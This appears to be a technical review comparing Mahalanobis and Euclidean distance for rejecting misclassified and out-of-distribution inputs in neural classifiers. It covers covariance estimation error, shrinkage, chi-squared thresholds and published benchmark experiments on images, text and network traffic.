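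If sending an input to a human reviewer costs a fraction $\lambda$ of what an error costs, rule A changes the total cost from 100 to $70 + 50\lambda$, which is lower when $\lambda$ is below 0.6. Rule B lowers the cost only when $\lambda$ is below 0.2.

Fan, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *GCUL*, write the same relationship in terms of the share of errors that a rule catches, $r_1$, and the share of correct answers that it rejects, $r_2$. With an overall error rate of $\varepsilon$, the rejection rate and selective risk are

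$$\rho = \varepsilon r_1 + (1-\varepsilon)r_2, \qquad 1-a_{\text{acc}} = \frac{\varepsilon(1-r_1)}{1-\rho}$$

Selective risk, the error rate on accepted inputs, is lower than the overall error rate $\varepsilon$ exactly when a rule rejects a larger fraction of misclassified inputs ($r_1$) than of correctly classified ones ($r_2$). Rule A rejects 30% of misclassified inputs and 2.2% of correctly classified ones, while rule B rejects 10% and 4.4%.

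The identity can also help check published results. Fan and colleagues report that their method raised accuracy on short emotional texts from 89.4% to 95.0% while rejecting 8.5% of them. If the labels had stayed the same, accuracy on the rejected texts would have been about 29%. But the method also retrains the classifier, so part of the gain may come from new labels. Separating the two effects with the identity also requires the new classifier's accuracy without rejection.

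When two rules share the same labels, the difference between them comes only from inputs that one rejects and the other accepts. If rules A and B agreed on half of their rejections, the entire gap of 2.1 percentage points would come from 50 of 1,000 inputs, so a difference measured on a small test set can easily be noise.

### When the distance also supplies the label

When the label comes from the nearest class mean instead of the output layer, switching the distance can change $a$ as well.

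We can add a second class to the two-dimensional example, with its mean at (6, 1) and the same covariance as the first, and keep the thresholds at 3.93 (Euclidean) and 2.45 (Mahalanobis). The input P = (4.5, 0) has a Euclidean distance of 4.5 to the original mean and 1.8 to the new one. Its Mahalanobis distances are 2.25 and 5.1. Both rules now accept P, but Euclidean distance assigns it to the new class and Mahalanobis distance to the original one. At least one of these labels is wrong, and the rejection rate does not reflect the error.

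The new class also changes the rejection rates, because another mean can only bring the nearest mean closer. The Euclidean rule now rejects about 2.5% of valid inputs instead of 5%, since inputs far to the right of the first class lie close to the second, and the reverse. The Mahalanobis rule still rejects about 5%. To restore the match, the Euclidean threshold has to fall to 3.3. With equally large classes, the results are then:

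| | Euclidean | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without rejection | 93.8% | 99.8% |
| Selective accuracy at 5% rejection | 93.5% | 99.98% |

Rejection makes the Euclidean system slightly worse. Its errors lie between the two classes, within 3.3 of the wrong mean, so it accepts practically all of them. The inputs it rejects lie on the outer sides of the classes, where its labels are right. Nearly all of the gap between the systems comes from the labels. If an output layer supplied the Mahalanobis labels and Euclidean distance served only to reject, selective accuracy would be about 99.8%. (The example is kind to Mahalanobis distance, since the classes are exactly Gaussian with a shared covariance.)

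The choice of distance can affect assigned labels even more in real embeddings. In *Do Vision CIL Methods Transfer to Protein?*, Gao (2026) took embeddings from five frozen, pretrained protein networks, reduced them to 256 dimensions, and assigned each enzyme to the nearest class mean. On a dataset with 348 classes, one network's embeddings gave 13.0% accuracy with Euclidean distance and 61.0% with Mahalanobis distance. On a second dataset, with 4,788 classes, the same network's embeddings gave 43.6% and 78.5%. Across all ten combinations of network and dataset, Mahalanobis distance was more accurate by 29 to 56 percentage points.

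Most of that gain came from rescaling individual coordinates. For the first network, a shared diagonal covariance matrix already reached 59.4% and 76.0% accuracy. Giving each class its own matrix lowered accuracy for all five networks on the smaller dataset but raised it for four of the five on the larger one. None of these systems rejected any inputs, so the results measure only classification accuracy. The networks were also not trained to separate these classes, which leaves more for the distance measure to correct.

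A smaller effect appears in Dai and Chauhan (2025), in *Continual Generalized Category Discovery*, whose system first learns half of the classes in an image collection from labelled examples. Over five further sessions, it has to find the other classes among unlabelled images. It groups the images into clusters, fits a Gaussian distribution with its own covariance to each, relabels the images by the nearest class, and refits. Dai and Chauhan replaced Mahalanobis with Euclidean distance and measured accuracy again:

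| Dataset | First session: Mahalanobis | First session: Euclidean | Final session: Mahalanobis | Final session: Euclidean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 91.7% | 90.5% | 81.2% | 76.1% |
| TinyImageNet | 88.3% | 87.6% | 74.5% | 70.3% |
| ImageNet-100 | 94.3% | 93.6% | 87.3% | 85.1% |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 85.7% | 83.8% | 66.4% | 55.8% |

Switching from Mahalanobis to Euclidean distance lowered final accuracy by about 5.6 percentage points on average, but by less than 2 points on any dataset in the first session, when all the labels were given. The gap grew later because the system learns from its own labels, so an early mistake distorts the next class it fits. On the bird images, average accuracy on newly found classes was 56% with Mahalanobis distance and 28% with Euclidean. A classifier with fixed classes has no such feedback, so the first-session gap is a better estimate of how much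 it would gain from Mahalanobis distance.

### Errors in the estimated covariance

So far we have assumed that the covariance is known exactly. In practice, it is estimated from a limited number of training examples, and Mahalanobis distance is much more sensitive to the resulting errors than Euclidean distance.

Take $n$ Gaussian training examples in $d$ dimensions with a known mean, and let $\hat\Sigma$ be the average of $(x_i-\mu)(x_i-\mu)^\top$. As before, the average squared distance of the training examples themselves equals the number of dimensions, since

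$$\frac1n\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}(x_i-\mu) = \operatorname{tr}(\hat\Sigma^{-1}\hat\Sigma) = d$$

whatever the true covariance is. For a fresh example, which played no part in the estimate, the expected value is larger. The expected inverse of $\hat\Sigma$ is $\frac{n}{n-d-1}\Sigma^{-1}$, so

$$E[d_M^2] = \frac{n\,d}{n-d-1}$$

| Training examples | Average for training examples | Average for fresh examples |
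|---|---|---|
| 600 | 512 | 3,531 |
| 1,000 | 512 | 1,051 |
| 5,000 | 512 | 571 |
| 50,000 | 512 | 517 |

With 1,000 training examples in 512 dimensions, a threshold that rejects 5% of those examples is a squared Mahalanobis distance of about 550. New valid inputs have an average squared distance of 1,051 with a standard deviation of about 94, so the system would reject nearly all of them. With 50,000 training examples, the average squared distance is only about 1% higher for new valid inputs than for training examples, and a threshold set the same way would reject about 7% of new valid inputs instead of 5%.

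Euclidean distance needs only the class means. Estimating a mean from 500 examples raises the average squared distance of a fresh example by 0.2%.

Resetting the threshold doesn't fully correct the inflation, because the inflation varies by direction. Suppose the true variance is 1 in all 512 directions. A covariance matrix estimated from 1,000 examples has eigenvalues that range from about 0.08 to 2.9 by chance. Mahalanobis distance then gives some directions 36 times as much weight as others, even though their true variances are equal. With 50,000 examples, the eigenvalues range from 0.81 to 1.21.

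Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, isolated this effect in a language model that sorts requests to a chatbot by purpose. They trained it on five examples per class and varied only the number of examples used to estimate the covariance of its 768-dimensional embeddings. Their formula subtracts the overall mean instead of the class means. The AUROC for detecting requests of an unknown kind rose from 85.0% with 60 examples to 98.9% with 30,000, and most of the improvement came within the first 400. The network was the same throughout, so its embeddings already contained the information needed to detect these requests.

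A badly estimated covariance can also give lower accuracy than using no covariance at all. Dai and Chauhan's system normally fits each covariance gradually, starting from the identity matrix. When they instead computed it directly from the examples, with 25 training images per class, first-session accuracy on the bird images fell from 85.7% to 55.3%. The Euclidean version reached 83.8%. But in a separate test, with every class labelled and no fine-tuning of the network, the direct estimate beat class means alone by 1.4 to 2.3 points on three of four datasets, including the birds. The harm evidently depends on details of the system as well as the number of examples.

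### The pseudoinverse and shrinkage

When there are too few examples for the estimated matrix to have an inverse, a common workaround is the pseudoinverse, which replaces $1/\lambda_i$ with zero wherever $\lambda_i$ is zero. Fortuna, a software library for uncertainty estimation, always uses the pseudoinverse. According to a comment in its code, this is a reasonable approach, and a matrix can be invertible in 64-bit arithmetic but not in 32-bit.

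The pseudoinverse avoids a crash, but it gives an enormous weight to a direction with tiny variance and no weight to a direction with none. Yet a deviation in a direction where the training data never vary ought to be the most suspicious kind. Talur and colleagues' 60 examples span at most 59 directions after subtracting the mean, so the distance gives no weight to at least 709 of the 768. An input could be arbitrarily far from the mean along those directions and still have a distance of zero.

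Shrinkage instead mixes the estimate with a round covariance matrix that has the same average variance:

$$\Sigma_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\hat\Sigma + \alpha\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\hat\Sigma)}{d}\,I$$

Every eigenvalue moves towards the average, and none can fall below $\alpha$ times the average, so the inverse always exists. At $\alpha = 0$ the distance is ordinary Mahalanobis distance, and at $\alpha = 1$ it ranks inputs in the same order as Euclidean distance. In the example with 1,000 points, $\alpha = 0.1$ reduces the spurious ratio between weights from 36 to 16.

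Talur and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.1$ throughout. With five examples per class, shrinkage raised the AUROC from 85.1% to 94.4% on one dataset, from 76.6% to 90.2% on another, and from 71.4% to 94.9% on a three-class version of the first. Setting $\alpha$ from the data with Ledoit and Wolf's formula, which minimizes the expected squared error of the covariance matrix, worked almost as well, as did keeping only the diagonal. On a dataset with 150 classes and ten examples of each, which gives 1,500 examples for estimating the covariance, shrinkage made no difference (96.1% either way).

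When the small variances are real, shrinkage can make the rule accept outliers. In the two-dimensional example, where the covariance is known, $\alpha = 0.2$ lowers the squared distance of Q = (0, 1) from 25 to 2.3. The squared threshold that rejects 5% of valid inputs is then about 4.4, so the rule accepts Q even though it lies five standard deviations from the mean.

Bolluyt and Comaniciu drop the lowest-variance directions, keeping enough to account for 95% or 99% of the total variance. Compared with the full Mahalanobis distance, this raised the AUROC by 1.7 to 7.8 points on ImageNet and changed it by about a point or less on three other datasets. The method removes noisy directions, but like the pseudoinverse, it can't detect an input that differs only in the directions left out.

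### Chi-squared thresholds

If the embeddings are Gaussian, a formula can set the threshold without held-out data. The squared Mahalanobis distance then follows a chi-squared distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom, provided that the mean and covariance are known, a standard result given in *Assessing and Visualizing Matrix Variate Normality* (2019). In 512 dimensions, the threshold that rejects 5% of valid inputs is 566, the value used above.

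Estimation error alone can make a chi-squared threshold unreliable. *New insights into the statistical properties of M-estimators* (2017) explains that squared Mahalanobis distances computed with an estimated covariance follow a different distribution, which approaches the chi-squared only as the sample grows. With 1,000 examples in 512 dimensions, the squared distances of fresh inputs average 1,051, so a chi-squared threshold of 566 would reject nearly all of them.

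Even with the right covariance, a modest departure from the Gaussian shape can cause far more valid inputs to be rejected than intended in high dimensions. Suppose that half of all valid inputs have a variance of 1.1 in every direction and the other half 0.9, so the overall covariance is still the identity matrix. In two dimensions, a chi-squared threshold set to reject 5% of valid inputs rejects 5.1%. In 512 dimensions, it rejects about 23%. The sum of 512 squared z-scores normally varies by only about 6%, so a 10% higher variance pushes nearly half of the first group over the threshold.

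Venkataramanan, Benbihi and colleagues (2023) say in *Gaussian Latent Representations for Uncertainty Estimation using Mahalanobis Distance in Deep Classifiers* that real classes depart from the Gaussian shape partly because a class often consists of several clusters, such as the same object seen from different angles. During training, their method therefore splits poorly classified classes into clusters that are closer to Gaussian, treats each cluster as a separate class, and pushes the clusters apart. It then uses the chi-squared formula to convert the squared distance into a number between 0 and 1.

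That number is the share of the class that lies farther from the mean than the input does. They interpret it as the probability that the input belongs to the class, which is a mistake even for perfectly Gaussian data. For members of the class, this share is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so half of them would get a "probability" below 50%. The number can still be used to rank inputs, because it falls steadily as the distance grows.

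### What held-out data can and can't repair

A threshold set on held-out data keeps the intended rejection rate even when the embeddings aren't Gaussian or the covariance estimate is poor. The remaining uncertainty depends on the size of the held-out set. With 1,000 examples, the true rejection rate will typically be within 0.7 percentage points of the target, and with 100 examples, within about 2.2. Gogulapati's certified thresholds rely on held-out data in the same way.

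But moving a threshold doesn't change the order of the inputs. With the covariance estimated from 1,000 examples in 512 dimensions, recalibrating on held-out data would raise the squared threshold from about 550 to about 1,210 and bring the rejection rate on valid inputs back to 5%. If a group of bad inputs had 10% more variance than valid inputs in every direction, the recalibrated rule would reject about 28% of them. A rule that used the true covariance and also rejected 5% of valid inputs would reject about 46%.

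The remaining loss can be large. In Talur and colleagues' experiment, both thresholds were set to accept 95% of valid requests. The system accepted 75% of the requests it should have rejected when the covariance was estimated from 60 examples, and 5% when it was estimated from 30,000.

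## Experiments that change only the distance

Bolluyt and Comaniciu's comparison on CLIP embeddings isolated the effect of the distance by keeping the network and its embeddings fixed and changing only the score. In most earlier experiments of this kind, published between 2018 and 2021, Mahalanobis distance performed better, and its reputation as the better detector comes largely from them. Those experiments tested OOD detection but not the detection of misclassified inputs.

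### The first comparison

Lee and colleagues trained a ResNet image classifier on CIFAR-10 and used TinyImageNet as the OOD set. They scored every image by Mahalanobis distance, Euclidean distance and softmax confidence. For each score they drew the curve that AUROC summarises, which plots the share of in-distribution images accepted against the share of OOD images accepted as the threshold moves. The Mahalanobis curve lay above the other two. They reported no AUROC for either plain distance on this pair of datasets, and the comparison covers one network and one OOD set.

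The paper's better-known figures come from a version of the Mahalanobis score with two additions. Input perturbation changes every pixel slightly before the distance is measured, in the direction that should shorten the distance to the nearest class. Layer combination takes a weighted sum of the distances at several layers, with learned weights. The table shows their effect for the same kind of network with SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, as the OOD set. ODIN is a detector that also perturbs the input but uses a score based on softmax confidence.

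| Score | AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 89.88% | 67.5% |
| ODIN | 96.65% | 13.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 93.92% | 45.5% |
| with input perturbation | 98.30% | 7.7% |
| with layer combination | 98.37% | 8.6% |
| with both | 99.14% | 3.6% |

Without the additions, Mahalanobis distance scored four points higher than softmax confidence but almost three points lower than ODIN, and it accepted nearly half of the house numbers. The comparison includes no Euclidean score with the same additions, so it is unclear how much the covariance matrix contributed to the 99.14%.

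The additions also require tuning, for which Lee and colleagues used 1,000 images from the OOD set. Kamoi and Kobayashi later tested the method on OOD sets other than the one used for tuning. With a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the full method reached an AUROC of 98.2% on TinyImageNet when they tuned it on TinyImageNet, but 58.4% when they tuned it on SVHN. On LSUN, a collection of scenes, the AUROC fell from 98.2% to 43.4%, which is worse than chance. The drop was much smaller for other networks. But an engineer usually can't know in advance which OOD inputs a system will receive, so the plain score is a better guide to how well the distance itself works.

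Kamoi and Kobayashi also examined why the perturbation helps. It is meant to shorten the distance, and it did for CIFAR-10 images. SVHN embeddings moved further, overshot the point of shortest distance and ended up farther away than they started. This part of the gain therefore comes from how strongly an embedding shifts when the image changes slightly, not from how the score weights each direction.

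Lee and colleagues also compared the two distances in a labelling task. They trained a ResNet on half of the CIFAR-100 classes and then added the others one at a time, computing a mean for each new class without retraining the network. They measured the area under a curve of accuracy on new classes against accuracy on old ones, which was 40.0% with Mahalanobis distance and 32.9% with Euclidean. When they started from all of CIFAR-100 and added 100 ImageNet classes, the areas were 22.1% and 17.1%. They used the distance only to assign labels and rejected no inputs, so these results support Mahalanobis distance only as a classifier.

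### Which directions produce the gain

Kamoi and Kobayashi quantified the comparison using a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the OOD set and neither of the two additions. Besides the full Mahalanobis distance, they computed partial distances, which sum the squared z-scores over only some of the 512 principal directions. They also tried a class-free Mahalanobis distance, which ignores the labels and measures from the overall mean of the training embeddings, using a covariance matrix estimated around that mean.

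| Score | Directions used | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, nearest class mean | all 512 | 93.92% |
| Mahalanobis, nearest class mean | top 9 | 88.09% |
| Mahalanobis, nearest class mean | other 503 | 94.05% |
| Class-free Mahalanobis | all 512 | 93.92% |
| Class-free Mahalanobis | other 503 | 93.94% |
| Euclidean | all 512 | 89.33% |

Mahalanobis distance beat Euclidean distance by 4.6 points, and the Euclidean score did no better than the softmax confidence that Lee and colleagues had measured on the same pair of datasets. The paper doesn't make clear which mean the Euclidean score uses, but it describes the score as the distance "from the mean", in the singular, which suggests the overall mean. If so, the Euclidean score should be compared with the class-free Mahalanobis distance, and the gap is still 4.6 points. Distance from the overall mean rates an input in the middle of all the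 classes as the safest, even if it is far from every one of them. Euclidean distance to the nearest class mean, which a system would normally use, might therefore have scored higher or lower than 89.33%.

The partial distances show that the gain comes from the low-variance directions. The 503 low-variance directions separated SVHN house numbers from CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 94.05%, compared with 88.09% for the nine high-variance ones. Dropping the top nine directions also left the AUROC almost unchanged, but this is weaker evidence because they supply less than 2% of the average squared Mahalanobis distance of the training data. Kamoi and Kobayashi also found that SVHN embeddings spread out more than CIFAR-10 embeddings even along directions in which the training data hardly vary, and Euclidean distance gives those directions very little weight.

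They then tested whether the low-variance directions help with classification. A simple classifier that used all 512 directions labelled 94.1% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. It also reached 94.1% with only the nine highest-variance directions, but just 20.5% with only the other 503. Guessing would give 10%. For this test they computed the directions without subtracting the class means, so these 503 directions correspond to the class-free score of 93.94%, not to the 94.05% in the table.

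The low accuracy partly follows from how the directions are computed. When the class means aren't subtracted, differences between classes count as variance. The means of ten classes span at most nine dimensions, so the top nine directions will tend to capture most of those differences. An experiment was needed to show whether the remaining directions, which are nearly useless for telling a cat from a truck, could still help detect an image of a house number.

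Kamoi and Kobayashi concluded that Mahalanobis distance works for a different reason than Lee and colleagues gave. Lee and colleagues derived the score from a classifier with Gaussian classes, but a score that ignores the classes did equally well. With input perturbation and layer combination, tuned on each OOD set, the class-free score stayed within 0.8 points of the original in all 18 combinations of network, training set and OOD set.

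If the conclusion is right, adding a softmax-based score should help, because it draws on different information. In most cases it did. For a DenseNet (another type of image classifier) trained on CIFAR-100 and tuned on SVHN, adding ODIN to the class-free score raised the AUROC on TinyImageNet from 74.1% to 86.3%. But for a ResNet in the same setting, adding ODIN lowered the AUROC from 85.1% to 70.0%, so combining the scores can worsen detection when the OOD inputs differ from those used for tuning.

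Directions that carry almost no information about the class are unlikely to show signs of misclassification. An advantage on house numbers is therefore weak evidence that Mahalanobis distance also catches more classification errors.

### Nearer images, noise and text

House numbers are easy to tell from animals and vehicles. In *SSD*, Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal (2021) examined the principal directions on a harder pair, with CIFAR-10 as the training distribution and CIFAR-100 as the OOD set. They trained their network without labels, pulling together the embeddings of two altered copies of the same picture and pushing apart those of different pictures. They then scaled the embeddings to unit length, modelled them as a single cluster, and measured how well each principal direction alone separated the two datasets.

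The directions with the largest eigenvalues, which dominate Euclidean distance, separated the datasets least. This extends Kamoi and Kobayashi's finding to a near-OOD set, at least for this kind of training. It isn't a full comparison, because Sehwag and colleagues give no AUROC for Euclidean distance, and results for single directions don't show how well a sum over all of them would work. Ren and colleagues proposed relative Mahalanobis distance for the opposite problem, described earlier, in which uninformative directions outweigh the useful ones.

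Other results from Sehwag and colleagues show how much the choice of OOD set matters. They also trained a network on CIFAR-100 in the ordinary way, with labels:

| OOD set | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 78.9% | 94.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 78.0% | 55.3% |

Mahalanobis distance looks far better than softmax confidence when the OOD set is house numbers, but it is barely better than chance when the OOD set is CIFAR-10. Lee and colleagues did not include this kind of test. Their OOD sets were house numbers, TinyImageNet and LSUN, and they used CIFAR-10 only for networks trained on house numbers.

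If the low-variance directions contain the signal, a detector might be able to use them without rescaling. Sjögren and Trygg (2021) tested a score that does this in *Out-of-Distribution Example Detection in Deep Neural Networks Using Distance to Modelled Embedding*. They removed the directions that account for 99% of the variation in the training embeddings and took the Euclidean length of what remained. They evaluated the score by the area under the precision-recall curve, which, like AUROC, covers all thresholds.

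Across the image and text experiments, this score beat the class-free Mahalanobis distance by 5.5 points on average, a difference that could easily be chance. It beat Mahalanobis distance measured from class means by 19 points. With a network trained on pictures of clothing, the version with class means failed completely to detect images of random noise. So Euclidean distance can do well once the high-variance directions are removed. But the experiments did not include a Euclidean score over all directions, which most systems would use.

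One of their text experiments suggests that rescaling can make detection worse. A network learned to label each word's part of speech in edited English, and the detectors had to tell words in tweets from words in edited English. Both full Mahalanobis distances failed, while the residual score and a Mahalanobis distance restricted to the high-variance directions succeeded. Neither of the successful scores divides by the smallest eigenvalues, so noise in the lowest-variance directions likely overwhelmed the full distances.

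Some of the strongest support for Mahalanobis distance also comes from text. Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, trained language models to sort requests to a digital assistant by purpose, the same kind of task that Talur and colleagues later used. The OOD inputs were requests that fitted none of the known purposes. Every version of Mahalanobis distance beat Euclidean distance "by a wide margin" on the embeddings of RoBERTa, a pretrained language model that they trained further on the requests, though they show the margin only in a chart.

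Their printed figures compare Mahalanobis distance with softmax confidence:

| Dataset | RoBERTa: softmax | RoBERTa: Mahalanobis | Small network: softmax | Small network: Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 (150 purposes) | 97.1% | 98.4% | 94.1% | 95.2% |
| ROSTD (12 purposes) | 99.3% | 99.8% | 95.2% | 98.1% |
| SNIPS (7 purposes, some held out as OOD) | 95.3% | 97.6% | 93.7% | 87.1% |

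The small network is convolutional and was trained from fixed word vectors. On SNIPS, its Mahalanobis score was worse than softmax confidence on average, although the results varied widely between runs.

Podolskiy and colleagues traced the difference between the networks to the shape of the embeddings. In the fine-tuned RoBERTa, the 150 class means of CLINC150 were almost exactly at right angles to one another and equally far from the origin. Known requests clustered tightly around these means, so they filled only a small part of the embedding space. In plots of each request's squared z-scores, the OOD requests stood out from about the 150th direction onwards. This pattern was absent in the small network and in RoBERTa before fine-tuning. The low-variance directions became informative only through training on the task, so an engineer can't count on them in a network that has only been pretrained.

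Many of the remaining errors involved requests close in meaning to a known one. CLINC150 has a class for sending a text message, and the system wrongly accepted a request to read a friend's text message. Some apparent errors were labeling mistakes in the dataset, such as a question about today's weather labeled OOD even though the assistant has a weather class.

### Where the distance mattered less, or Euclidean won

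Kamoi and Kobayashi reported exceptions to their own finding. They tested prototypical and matching networks, which learn embeddings in which closeness to a few labelled examples decides the class, and compared them with ordinary classifiers of the same size. One test used handwritten characters from many alphabets, with handwritten letters and digits from another collection as the OOD set. The other used photographs of birds, with ImageNet pictures as the OOD set. Because there were so many classes, they used the class-free version of the Mahalanobis score. These are the AUROCs for a four-layer network:

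| Type of network | Characters: Mahalanobis | Characters: Euclidean | Birds: Mahalanobis | Birds: Euclidean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 80.7% | 47.5% | 60.2% | 52.7% |
| Prototypical network | 80.3% | 84.7% | 62.0% | 55.7% |
| Matching network | 57.5% | 72.4% | 64.1% | 53.5% |

Euclidean distance did better for both distance-trained networks on the characters and worse everywhere else, including with a larger network on the birds. The training method plausibly explains the character results. A softmax classifier's predictions leave the lengths in its embedding space largely undetermined, as the earlier rescaling argument showed. A prototypical network classifies by Euclidean distance, so training makes those lengths informative, and whitening removes that information. But the same explanation should apply to the birds, where Mahalanobis distance did better.

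The character results are also inconsistent. Beside each AUROC, Kamoi and Kobayashi list the share of OOD inputs rejected when the threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, and for the characters this share is always above 95%. A detector that good would have an AUROC of at least 90%, so one of the two columns must be wrong, which makes the Euclidean wins less certain.

In *OODformer*, Koner, Sinhamahapatra and colleagues (2021) found that the choice of distance hardly mattered for a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet and trained further on CIFAR-10. Mahalanobis distance and cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two embeddings, performed almost equally well. Euclidean distance was somewhat worse, but all three were within about two points of one another. Their Mahalanobis distance uses a separate covariance matrix for each class, so this is not quite a test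 of the tied version.

There was also little room for a difference, because the network reached an AUROC of 98.6% on CIFAR-100 and 99.2% on LSUN with Mahalanobis distance. A small gap can still matter at this level, because a drop from 98.6% to 96.6% would more than double the share of pairs in the wrong order, from 1.4% to 3.4%. The result of Koner and colleagues is therefore better evidence that either distance is adequate with a strong embedding than that the two are interchangeable.

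*The Split Protocol Decides the Result* (2026) also found a near-tie, though its scores were further from perfect. It studied networks that identify which application produced a stream of encrypted internet traffic. The OOD inputs were streams from applications absent from training. In each of 15 training runs, all the rejection rules scored the same frozen embeddings. With thresholds that accepted 95% of known traffic, softmax confidence accepted 61% of the unknown streams, distance to the nearest class prototype (a single point that represents the class) accepted 34%, and Mahalanobis distance accepted 33%. The one-point difference between the two distances is not meaningful, because the Mahalanobis figure had a standard deviation of 10 points across runs.

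The shape of the embeddings seemed to matter more. Among five versions of the network, those that separated the known applications more cleanly tended to be worse at rejecting unknown ones (the correlation between class separation and AUROC was −0.88), though five versions are too few to establish a rule.

Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues (2026), in *COMBOOD*, tested the compromise described earlier, which adds a constant $C$ to every eigenvalue. They tried the full range from Mahalanobis to Euclidean distance and found that $C=1$ worked well on every network and dataset. Because they had first scaled each feature to variance 1, this setting gives the same ranking as shrinkage with $\alpha=0.5$, halfway between the two distances.

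This result is limited evidence about embeddings for two reasons. Rajasekaran and colleagues computed these distances mainly on the largest and smallest values entering each activation layer, which gives far fewer numbers than an embedding has. Their initial scaling also divided every coordinate by its standard deviation, so even the Euclidean end of their range corresponds to a Mahalanobis distance that ignores correlations.

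Each of these studies tested only one or a few networks, which is weak evidence for a general ranking. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) found that the performance of Mahalanobis distance varied widely across 44 image models, and that scaling the embeddings to unit length made it more consistent.

### How many inputs do both distances reject?

None of these experiments reports how many inputs one distance rejects and the other accepts. AUROC doesn't determine that number, because two scores can have the same AUROC and still rank individual inputs very differently.

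The "statistically indistinguishable" scores on internet traffic are possible whether the two distance rules agree on almost every unknown stream or disagree on most of them. The rules rejected about 67% and 66% of the unknown streams. If they rejected almost the same ones, switching rules would change the decision on about 1% of unknown streams. But if both rules rejected only 33% of the streams and exactly one rule rejected each of the others, the totals would be the same, and switching would change the decision on 67% of unknown streams.

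Counting the overlap requires no new training. An engineer can set both thresholds to reject the same share of held-out inputs, then group the inputs in a labelled test set by which rules reject them (both, only one or neither). Doing this separately for correctly classified, misclassified and OOD inputs would show the benefits and drawbacks of switching distances.

The count would also show whether to use both distances together. In the two-dimensional Gaussian example, rejecting an input whenever either rule flags it would catch both P and Q, but it would also reject about 7.5% of valid inputs instead of 5%. If the two rules catch mostly the same bad inputs in a real network, combining them would add false alarms and catch few additional bad inputs.

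## Near inputs and lost directions, where Mahalanobis fails

With Sehwag and colleagues' CIFAR-100 network, Mahalanobis distance detected images of house numbers well but did little better than chance on CIFAR-10, whose animals and vehicles resemble the training classes. Several studies have since diagnosed similar failures. These failures matter for the choice of distance only if Euclidean distance would have done better, and most of the studies did not measure that.

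### Relative Mahalanobis distance

In 2021 Ren and colleagues tested the same pair of datasets with a network trained from scratch on CIFAR-100. For each principal direction, they compared the average squared z-score of CIFAR-10 images with that of CIFAR-100 test images. The CIFAR-10 averages were clearly larger along the 120 directions with the most variance and similar along the rest. Ordinary variation along the remaining directions obscured the difference in the top 120, and Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 74.91%.

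Summing over only the top directions raised the AUROC to at most 79.72%, with 76 of them, but finding the number 76 required OOD images. Ren and colleagues proposed a correction with nothing to tune. It fits one more Gaussian to all the training embeddings together, regardless of class, with overall mean $\mu_0$ and a covariance $\Sigma_0$ around that mean. The relative Mahalanobis distance to class $c$ is the difference between two squared distances:

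$$d_R(z,c) = (z-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c) - (z-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma_0^{-1}(z-\mu_0)$$

The score is the smallest $d_R$ over all classes. Up to an additive constant, $d_R$ is twice the logarithm of the ratio of the embedding's density under the overall Gaussian to its density under the class Gaussian.

The subtraction exactly cancels the contribution of most directions. The overall covariance $\Sigma_0$ is the tied covariance plus the covariance of the class means, and the means of $C$ classes differ along at most $C-1$ dimensions. After whitening with the tied covariance, both Gaussians have variance 1 in every direction outside those dimensions, so a deviation there adds the same amount to both distances. The score therefore depends on at most 99 numbers per input with 100 classes, and at most nine with ten classes. These numbers also determine the class probabilities in linear discriminant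 analysis.

Unlike softmax confidence, the relative distance still grows as an input moves away from all the classes. In the earlier example of two classes on a line, with means at 0 and 4 and a standard deviation of 1, the overall mean is 2 and the overall variance is 5. The remote input at −6 has a relative distance of 23.2, compared with −0.8 for an input exactly at a class mean. The relative distance can also distinguish an ambiguous input from a clear one at the same Mahalanobis distance. An input at 2, halfway between the classes, and one at −2, where the label is almost certainly right, both have a squared Mahalanobis distance of 4, but their relative distances are 4 and 0.8.

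Ren and colleagues tested the correction only on near-OOD inputs. The DNA network in the table learned to recognise ten classes of bacteria from short DNA sequences, and its OOD inputs came from 60 other classes. BERT is a pretrained language model. The table omits softmax confidence where the network had no output layer for the task.

| Network | Training data | OOD inputs | Mahalanobis | Relative | Softmax |
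|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 74.91% | 81.01% | 80.14% |
| Trained from scratch | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 88.49% | 89.71% | 89.27% |
| Trained from scratch | Bacterial DNA | Other bacteria | 53.10% | 68.98% | 66.53% |
| Vision transformer, pretrained only | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 67.19% | 79.91% | |
| Vision transformer, fine-tuned | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 94.42% | 93.09% | 92.30% |
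| BERT, pretrained only | CLINC150 | Unknown requests | 75.48% | 91.98% | |
| BERT, fine-tuned | CLINC150 | Unknown requests | 97.92% | 97.62% | 96.99% |

For the network trained from scratch, the relative distance beat softmax confidence by less than a point on both image pairs, so it mostly made up for what the plain distance had lost. After fine-tuning on the task, the plain distance was slightly better than the relative one for both the vision transformer and BERT. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning removes the uninformative features, leaving little for the relative distance to correct. DNA was an exception, where the plain distance reached 55.87% and the relative one 72.04% with a fine-tuned BERT-style model.

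Later results fit this pattern. Janiak and colleagues found the largest gains on networks that had not been fine-tuned on ImageNet. On 12 networks trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet, both versions averaged an FPR@95 of 37.2%. Li and colleagues found that the relative version barely improved results for ImageNet vision transformers and sometimes made them worse.

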